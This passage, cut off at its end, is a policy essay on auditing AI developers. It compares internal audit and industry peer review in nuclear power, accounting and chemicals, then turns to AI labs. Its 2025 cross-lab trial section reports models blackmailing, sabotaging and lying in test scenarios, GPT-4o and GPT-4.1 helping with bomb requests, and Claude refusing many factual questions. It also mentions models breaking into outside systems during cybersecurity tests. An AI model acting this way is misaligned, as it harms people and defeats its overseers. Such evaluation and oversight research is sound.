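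In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas once a year. But Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They recommend annual audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent ones for areas that change quickly or have just had an incident. When something unexpected happens, auditors could carry out a rapid review in 6 to 8 weeks, but this would give only limited assurance and still take up to half the time between releases. Automated checks that run continuously could cover some of the time between audits, particularly for access controls and logs, but building them takes specialist skills, and the checks also need auditing.

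The last choice is what auditors may see. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, but every additional person who can reach a model's weights makes theft easier. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types:

| Information | Examples | What auditors can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for a decision |
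| Procedural | Operating procedures, testing methods | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Logs, test results, model weights | Whether models and automated controls behave as claimed |

They see little reason to withhold structural information. For technical information, they recommend safeguards such as isolated rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. OpenAI used a similar approach when it gave Apollo Research limited access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still can't provide the evidence, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

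### What developers disclose

At least two years ago, Schuett concluded from public information that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function of the kind he proposed. In his 2022 paper, he noted that Alphabet and Microsoft had internal audit teams, but said that such teams at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. Since then, many developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires them to make somebody responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The assessor does not have to be an independent internal audit unit.

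The 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy. Anthropic does not disclose who carries out these reviews, how often they take place or whether it will publish the results. The policy's list of governance measures also includes a roughly annual outside review of procedural compliance, but no internal audit unit that reports to the board.

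An earlier self-review shows why these details matter. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists four shortfalls that it disclosed in October 2024. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, and had not designed its tests in one area to establish a required safety margin. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. In three cases, it responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests, but the same company had written the rule, missed the deadline, judged the consequences and relaxed the rule.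 An internal auditor reporting to the board could have given an independent view on whether the new interval was safe.

Anthropic has also published an internal stress-testing team's review of its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. The review gives outsiders a rare look at staff challenging a company's safety case, although it covers one report rather than the company's controls as a whole. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a different kind of check, a central process for verifying before a release that staff have dealt with the risks. In the three lines model, this check belongs with the risk team, because it is part of the release process that internal auditors would examine.

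### Pressure from management

Internal auditors should have the best access and be able to start soonest, but managers influence their budgets and careers. Reporting to the board reduces that pressure if the board also appoints the chief audit executive, sets the team's budget and decides on pay. Executives then can't quietly shrink the team after an unwelcome finding. The board can't do much about an auditor who hopes to return to a research job and doesn't want to offend a future manager.

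The reporting line also helps only if the board hears of problems in time and can act on them. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve the company's regular risk reports. The board receives each report afterwards, along with the internal feedback on it. Its approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers already pose. Otherwise, a warning in the feedback could reach directors after executives have decided. Even a board with formal power may struggle to use it. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but some of the directors responsible had to resign after criticism from staff and a public outcry.

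Protections for staff address a different problem, which is that raising a concern can put their jobs at risk. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed, and sees a 5% chance that raising a concern will lead to dismissal. The expected loss is $100,000, and the engineer gains little from speaking up. Anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation lower that 5%. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The 2026 version offers more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including those the company could not substantiate.

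These protections can't guarantee anonymity in a small team. They also don't help with problems nobody has noticed, or force the company to fix reported ones.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a board is receiving good audits or merely reassuring ones. A company could make its internal audits easier to trust by publishing their scope and overall conclusions, and by letting an outside reviewer repeat a sample of the work.

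### Comprehension audits

Auditors who interview staff assume that the staff understand what they have built. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code, which makes that assumption less safe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing staff's understanding directly.

An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and study its code and history. The people responsible would then attend a meeting at short notice, similar to an oral exam and perhaps 90 minutes long. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. They would have to show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. For each important aspect,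 at least one of them would have to answer adequately. They would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, beyond what the field already understands.

If the group failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the group could show that it understood that work. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no disciplinary action, since the threat of discipline would encourage them to cram or bluff.

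Auditors could check only a sample. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* randomly chosen audits is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one poorly understood but critical component. To find such a component, auditors would have to choose some projects by risk.

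Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to see whether human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human review comments per line fell by 54% for changes with no detected AI use. For changes that used AI, the rate in June 2026 was 64% below the overall rate in early 2024. These results suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but comment rates don't measure understanding, and practice inside frontier developers may differ.

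No developer has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer outside auditors who work within the company for months, but they say an internal audit team could also do the job. They acknowledge that managers might press internal auditors to overlook a failure when a release is due. That pressure could be stronger than in ordinary internal audits, because a failed comprehension audit would stop the release automatically. Under the proposal, a review board, which could be a regulator or an internal team, would hear appeals and oversee the auditors. If the auditors are employees, the board should come from outside and have access to recordings of the meetings, so that it can check the passes as well as the failures.

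## Peer review in nuclear power, accounting and chemicals

Unlike internal auditors, reviewers from other companies in the same industry don't depend on the audited company's managers for their careers, and they know the work better than most outsiders. But they may be lenient to protect the industry's reputation, or in the hope of similar treatment when their own company is reviewed. The US nuclear power industry has used peer review for more than four decades, and the regulator credits it with much of the industry's safety record. In accounting, peer review lost public trust after a scandal, and in the chemical industry a looser version seems to have achieved little.

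### A review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Eighteen months earlier, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered essentially the same failure, but a shift supervisor worked out what was happening in time to prevent damage. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, according to Devanney, a critic of US nuclear regulation. In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and to review one another's plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

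The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It described review teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff of other plants who joined for that one review. These visiting staff could not work for the utility under review.

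A review took five to six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It then spent a week writing its report, and perhaps another going through it with INPO's president. INPO has since tried other schedules. In a pilot at the Prairie Island plant, the team spent a week on site and a week drafting in Atlanta, and then a smaller group returned to check the findings (Utilities Service Alliance, 2019).

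On site, the reviewers mostly watch people work. They observe maintenance jobs, control-room crews handling simulated emergencies and, where possible, start-ups and shutdowns. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its standards often exceed legal requirements. In a 2021 review of one plant, 20 evaluators followed jobs across the site for two weeks and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement, according to Bradshaw (2021), a union representative.

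The review ends with a meeting at which the team gives its results to the utility's chief executive. The team may add subjective comments to warn of problems that have not yet affected performance, according to INPO's chapter in *The United States of America Tenth National Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

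The ratings are private, but at INPO's annual conference, INPO's president read out every site's rating to the chief executives, without their staff in the room. About 40% of sites received a 1, 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

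The ratings also affect a plant's insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which they own jointly, and NEIL charges less to insure sites with better ratings. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried.

After the review, the plant writes a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO checks that the plant has carried it out. Weak plants get more visits and help from other utilities. If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

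Since 2021 INPO has concentrated on the weaker plants. Full reviews now alternate with smaller visits, about two years apart, with a basic team of only four people. Between visits, INPO staff monitor performance data from every plant. This saves good plants a lot of trouble, but INPO depends on the data to detect a decline that a larger team might have noticed on site.

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, which lowers the risk of exposure described in the candour condition. Members must not pass reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO removes the site's name when it shares a lesson with other plants. But confidentiality doesn't cover breaches of federal rules. INPO tells the utility to report a breach, and if the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

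### Reviews across borders

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, runs similar reviews worldwide. Its teams usually have 18 to 25 people and assess plants against standards it shares with INPO. A full INPO review of a US plant now counts as a WANO review. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), this centre works with plants in the US, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

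Peer review is harder across borders. US export controls have increasingly limited what INPO can share with WANO. Operators outside the US voluntarily follow INPO's rules for escalating problems, and they answer to different regulators. They also lack US operators' shared liability, so WANO probably has fewer ways to pressure an operator that ignores its advice.

### Why utilities listen

Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the utilities' belief that an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best ones. They had good reason to believe this, since Germany went on to close all its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

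US law also makes reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, a large reactor's owner must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible surcharge of 5%. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million for an accident at a rival's plant.

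Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO because of this shared liability. The liability may have prompted them to act, but it doesn't fully explain why they still pay for INPO. INPO's annual budget of about $110 million comes to roughly $1.2 million per reactor, while an owner can owe at most about $166 million per reactor for one accident. INPO would have to prevent an accident that triggers the maximum payment about once every 140 years for the savings in liability alone to cover its budget.

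Utilities get a more regular return from plants that break down less. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. If that is right, INPO's dues pay for themselves if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years. Much of the reviewers' advice therefore also makes money for the plant, which makes it easier to accept.

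Utilities have another reason to listen to INPO because the NRC can order a plant to shut down, a power INPO lacks. In the 1980s one utility resisted INPO for more than two years, until the NRC used that power.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

The utility was Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a company executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

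In December 1984 INPO's reviewers found clear evidence that performance at the plant was declining, and they told the chief executive about weak supervision and accountability. INPO scheduled the next review early, for December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate found management so defensive at the meeting afterwards that he sent the chief executive a special letter. INPO checked progress in April 1986 and raised the rating to 4 after a third review that autumn. *Peach Bottom chronology*, by the nuclear safety campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that INPO identified 431 shortfalls in one of its assessments before the shutdown.

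On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. In the company's later internal interviews, people alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights there.

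Accounts differ on how much INPO had to do with the shutdown. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order. Pate's letter, written within a year of the events, gives a different explanation. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when nothing changed, they reported the operators to the NRC. INPO had correctly diagnosed bad management, but it learned how badly the operators were behaving only after the shutdown, probably because operators were unlikely to sleep on duty in front of 20 visitors.

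INPO's influence grew after the shutdown. An industry panel formed by INPO told the company that responsibility lay with senior management as well as the operators. The company's recovery plan nevertheless treated the problems as mainly the plant's. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC rejected that view and that its chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called his strongest "tongue-lashing". In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented further criticism in October, the company's chief executive asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

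Pate then asked the company to give his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. Other utilities took this as proof that INPO had real power, but the case also shows how long a company could resist private criticism. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first rating of 5, although the National Commission states that a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO became much harder to ignore once the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it.

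### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's performance has improved greatly since 1979. A year after Three Mile Island, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. They also have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. The NRC placed 90 of the 95 operating reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

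The improvement has several other explanations. Devanney, who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, still attributes much of the improvement in the 1980s to rising demand for electricity, because utilities had built more capacity than they needed. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Some weak plants closed, which raised the average, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep plants running. Since every US utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members.

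If the US fleet had a meltdown every 16 years on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through the 47 years since 1979 without one. The absence of another meltdown is therefore good evidence against a very high accident rate, but it can't show whether INPO made a rare event ten times rarer. INPO probably deserves a good deal of credit for reliability, since its reviewers worked directly on the causes of shutdowns, but its effect on the chance of a major accident is much less certain.

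Peer review's best-known failure also happened at Davis-Besse, the plant whose lesson never reached Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though INPO reviewed the plant regularly and the NRC had inspectors stationed there. In 2003, after several cases of corrosion from such leaks, INPO began sending specialists to look for it.

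The failure raises doubts about how much a second overseer adds. Suppose INPO and the NRC each miss a given problem 20% of the time. If they search independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same misleading records from the plant, both could miss it close to 20% of the time. The NRC's oversight process uses operating data that INPO collects, which saves work but makes the two overseers less independent.

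The National Commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. Devanney objects that the large utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome new competitors. The Union's criticism matters more for safety, although INPO's treatment of Philadelphia Electric shows that it could be harsh with a dues-paying member.

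### Accounting firms before and after Enron

US accounting firms began reviewing one another in the 1970s, after a series of scandals, to avoid government regulation. A firm that audited public companies had to be reviewed every three years. Reviewers looked at its manuals, interviewed staff and examined the working papers from its audits. They published an opinion that was unmodified (a pass), modified or adverse.

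Accounting firms chose their own reviewers, usually other accounting firms. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, so reviewers had a commercial reason to be lenient. Bad opinions were rare. Of the 267 reports in the study that listed two weaknesses, 255 still gave the firm a pass.

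In December 2001 the accounting firm Deloitte gave its rival Arthur Andersen a clean review. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting fraud. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who can't be current employees of accounting firms, and gets its money from fees on public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years.

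This change made the inspectors more independent, but it didn't make their reports more useful to clients. Lennox and Pittman measured usefulness by whether firms gained or lost market share after a report. Earlier research had found that firms gained clients the year after a clean peer review and lost them the year after a bad one, but PCAOB reports had no such effect. Peer reviews continued after 2002 but mostly covered audits of private companies, and public companies paid less attention to them. The firms with the worst earlier reviews were the most likely to leave the programme.

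The main reason seems to be what the reports contained. Peer reviewers disclosed weaknesses in a firm's quality controls and gave an overall opinion. The PCAOB listed faults in particular audits but gave no overall grade. The law also forbids it to publish criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman concluded that outsiders knew less about the quality of accounting firms under the new system.

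Their test measures what clients believed, not how well firms audited. A study they cite by Gunny and Zhang reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that firms whose PCAOB reports disclosed breaches of accounting rules had clients with less reliable earnings figures, while peer reviews showed no significant link with reliability. In another study they cite, 22 of 316 PCAOB reports on small firms (7%) disclosed that the inspection had led a client to correct its published accounts. So the inspectors did find serious errors, even if clients learned little from the reports.

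The PCAOB has since added a section on further types of deficiency to its reports on the six largest firms, according to its speech *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. The section on judging audits discusses whether the rate of deficiencies measures audit quality. Replacing peer review with a public body hasn't made oversight permanent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed the provision, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members.

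### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. In its early years the programme relied mainly on companies' self-assessments, so it was a much weaker form of peer oversight than INPO's reviews.

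King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They suggested that such a programme, if it has no sanctions, attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

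The National Commission gives a more favourable account, in which executives of leading companies pressed others at industry meetings to adopt the codes. Both accounts could be true, because a company can adopt a code without reducing its emissions much. An executive at a meeting can easily ask whether a rival has signed up, but can't judge its emissions without checked data. King and Lenox's comparison was not an experiment, and companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even so, it is better evidence about results than reports of pressure at meetings.

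### Conditions for peer review

Peer review worked better in nuclear power even though INPO kept its ratings secret and the accounting reviews were public, so publishing the results doesn't explain the difference. The three industries differ more clearly on six other points, all of which an outsider could check with access to a scheme's rules and records.

| Test | US nuclear power | Accounting before 2002 | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
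|---|---|---|---|
| Would a serious failure at one company cost its rivals more than the reviews do? | Yes, through liability and public reaction | Only partly, since rivals can take over its clients | Partly, through the industry's reputation |
| Can the company choose or replace its reviewers? | No | Yes | It mostly assessed itself |
| Do reviewers watch the work as it happens? | Yes, including simulated emergencies | Mostly not, since they relied on papers and interviews | Mostly not |
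| Do bad results reach people who can act on them? | Yes, the chief executive, rival executives and the insurer | Yes, but bad results were rare | Companies faced questions from peers, mostly without checked results |
| Does ignoring a finding cost the company something? | Yes, but slowly at Peach Bottom | Rarely | Rarely |
| Can a regulator stop dangerous work using its own evidence? | Yes, though it shares some data with INPO | Not routinely, since no public body inspected the firms | For some breaches of pollution law |

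Three industries are too few to show which of these conditions are necessary. Some must also matter more than others, since Davis-Besse met nearly all of them and the corrosion still went unnoticed. But the conditions can be tested. Bad ratings should be rarer in a scheme that lets companies replace their reviewers than in one that assigns them. Where ignoring a finding has no consequences, serious findings should more often remain unfixed a year later. If a scheme did not meet one of the conditions and its members still fixed serious problems promptly, that condition would not be necessary.

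Changes in US nuclear power may soon test two of the conditions. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others say they may join later. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, and they have yet to see INPO save them any money. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections at existing plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he describes INPO's reviews as far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

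Fewer NRC inspections would be reasonable if INPO's authority came entirely from its members. If it also depends on the NRC, as Peach Bottom suggests, the cuts could weaken the INPO reviews meant to make up for them. Plants would then take longer to fix the problems INPO finds, and the delays would appear in INPO's records well before any accident. Those records are confidential, so outsiders would learn of the delays only if INPO published at least industry-wide figures on overdue repairs.

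## Peer review between AI developers

AI developers employ many of the people best able to judge one another's work, but they have no counterpart to INPO. In 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, twice proposed that developers review one another. Anthropic and OpenAI had tried something similar on a small scale in 2025.

### Musk's proposals

In an interview that The Economist published in July 2026, Musk called on the leading AI companies to talk every few weeks about safety and security, and to give rivals a week or two to examine a new model before its release. He argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release, whereas "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). According to CNA, Musk said that if a company failed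 to deal with serious concerns, "that would be the moment for government to step in".

In September, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Elon Musk proposed that each company run its own safety tests on every other company's models. He wanted SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to take part, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reports that he thought China would probably agree. Musk conceded that the method was imperfect but expected it to make finding problems far more likely.

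If each of the nine companies in the scheme released about three major models a year, each would have to review about 24 models a year from its eight rivals. At a week or two per review, that is 24 to 48 weeks of work.

Musk's rivals had not accepted the idea when he spoke in September, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. They seem to prefer reviewers who don't compete with them. Two days before Musk spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that outside evaluators work inside the companies. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify whether everyone was slowing down. The White House pledge of late September also calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, which would seem to exclude competitors.

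Both of Musk's versions would also happen late in a model's development. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, so rivals who received a finished model a week before release could not have prevented it. The regular calls might have been more useful. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An early warning from one company might have helped the other, just as a warning from Davis-Besse might have helped Three Mile Island.

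### The 2025 trial

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each tested the other's models through the ordinary developer interface and relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

| | Anthropic tests OpenAI's models | OpenAI tests Anthropic's models |
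|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's, resisting tricks, factual accuracy, scheming |
| Main weakness found | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions |
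| Main strength found | o3 did as well as Claude or better on most tests | Claude matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret |
| Main fault in the testing | Software built for Claude caused errors in other models | An automated grader marked some safe answers as failures |

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude invented scenarios and played the user, and another copy of Claude scored the results. The misuse scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. When the scenario's instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with bombs or terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. In a scenario that gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and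 o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter that scenario for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with Claude's.

OpenAI (2025) ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would break promises, fake results or sabotage a task, and then lie about it. Its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did so least often. OpenAI had developed most of these scenarios against its own smaller models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Claude refused to answer many questions in tests without web access. In one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude but also made up more answers.

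Each company's test software suited its own models. Anthropic's required models to call tools in a format unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI tested whether models could be tricked into answering 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations, and Claude appeared slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures and attributed most of the gap to the automated grader, which penalised Claude for declining requests indirectly. A less scrupulous rival could have misled readers by publishing only the raw scores.

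The trial provides little evidence of whether rivals would be as fair when more depended on the result. Both companies published unflattering findings about each other, but the models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch. GPT-5 was not available during the testing, and OpenAI released it before the results came out.

Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, the security of its model weights or how its executives decide on a release. They also didn't test the finished products, which have additional safeguards. The exercise was an evaluation rather than an audit, because neither company checked the other against agreed criteria. Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, had improved significantly on misuse, and OpenAI made a similar claim for GPT-5, but these were the companies' own assessments, which neither checked for the other.

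Both companies called the exercise useful. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had mostly confirmed its existing priorities, though some covered situations it had not explored. Bowman and colleagues still expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of work to organise and reviewers don't know the other company's models well. They see more promise in publishing the tests so that anyone can run them. This would take less work, but developers could then train their models to pass, and running published tests wouldn't show outsiders how carefully a company does its own testing.

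### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI was not a member when Musk made his first proposal. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, after a year of work with company lawyers on what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

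The agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that discovers a way around its model's safeguards can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of such workarounds and improved safety protocols, and the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member AI companies.

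None of this amounts to review, because each member decides what to disclose and nobody from another company checks whether it left something out. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that members don't share unreleased models with one another. The Forum does part of INPO's job by passing lessons between companies, but only about problems that a member has noticed and wants to reveal.

### Shared losses and a weak regulator

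AI developers' fortunes are linked, like those of nuclear utilities. After Amodei's call to slow down, AI-linked shares fell around the world, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10% in a day. An accident that led to strict new rules could have a similar effect.

But a developer can also gain from a rival's accident. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy dangerous products, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. If he is right, some customers who leave one developer will go to another. Suppose one developer's accident would cost a rival $20 billion through new rules and lost trust but bring it $5 billion in new business. A review that made the accident one percentage point less likely would be worth $150 million to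 the rival. If the new business were worth $25 billion, the rival would gain more from the accident than it lost.

Shared liability would make that outcome less likely, and the effect would be stronger in AI than in nuclear power because there are so few companies. If six developers split a $6 billion bill equally, each would owe $1 billion, while the same bill split equally across 95 reactors would be about $63 million per reactor.

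It would be harder to set up, however. The blogger aashishreddy points out that nuclear insurers could estimate risks because reactor designs were fairly stable and earlier incidents provided data. AI models change quickly, and insurers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. It may also be hard to prove that a model caused harm if, for instance, several people acted on its advice before anyone got hurt.

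AI developers also lack common standards like INPO's, since each writes its own tests. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 trial that standardised testing software would make future exercises easier, and said the US and British governments' AI testing institutes could help.

Musk's July proposal also depends on a government willing to act on a warning. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models, but in September he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the private sector was the right place to deal with those fears, though the government would use law enforcement where necessary. A developer that expects no intervention can disregard a rival's warning, much as Philadelphia Electric disregarded INPO's before the NRC shut its plant.

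### Trade secrets

Utilities could let one another's staff into their plants in the 1980s because most sold electricity in separate territories and hardly competed. AI developers compete directly, so the reviewers would be the people a developer most wants to hide its methods from.

A developer might refuse peer review because being candid with a rival could expose its trade secrets. Suppose a review would provide advice worth $5 million but carry a 1% chance of revealing a training method worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so the developer is better off without the review. If the chance of a leak were halved, the expected loss would equal the value of the advice.

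Even access through an ordinary interface carries some risk. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that this transfers the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A reviewer who could send unlimited questions to an unreleased model could collect training material while appearing to test it. The developer under review could limit the number of questions and keep the answers on its own computers, though tight limits would weaken the tests.

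These concerns are greatest for the Chinese companies in Musk's proposal. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business commentary citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Forum to share methods for detecting Chinese distillation. The three companies are unlikely to give early access to the companies they are trying to keep out. US export controls, which already restrict what INPO may share, could also restrict what they may share. US companies can test Chinese models more easily, because some leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. They can examine those models without permission, but only after release, when nobody can withdraw them.

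A deeper audit would require much more trust. To judge how well a company protects its model weights, a reviewer has to learn where the protection is weak.

### Competition law

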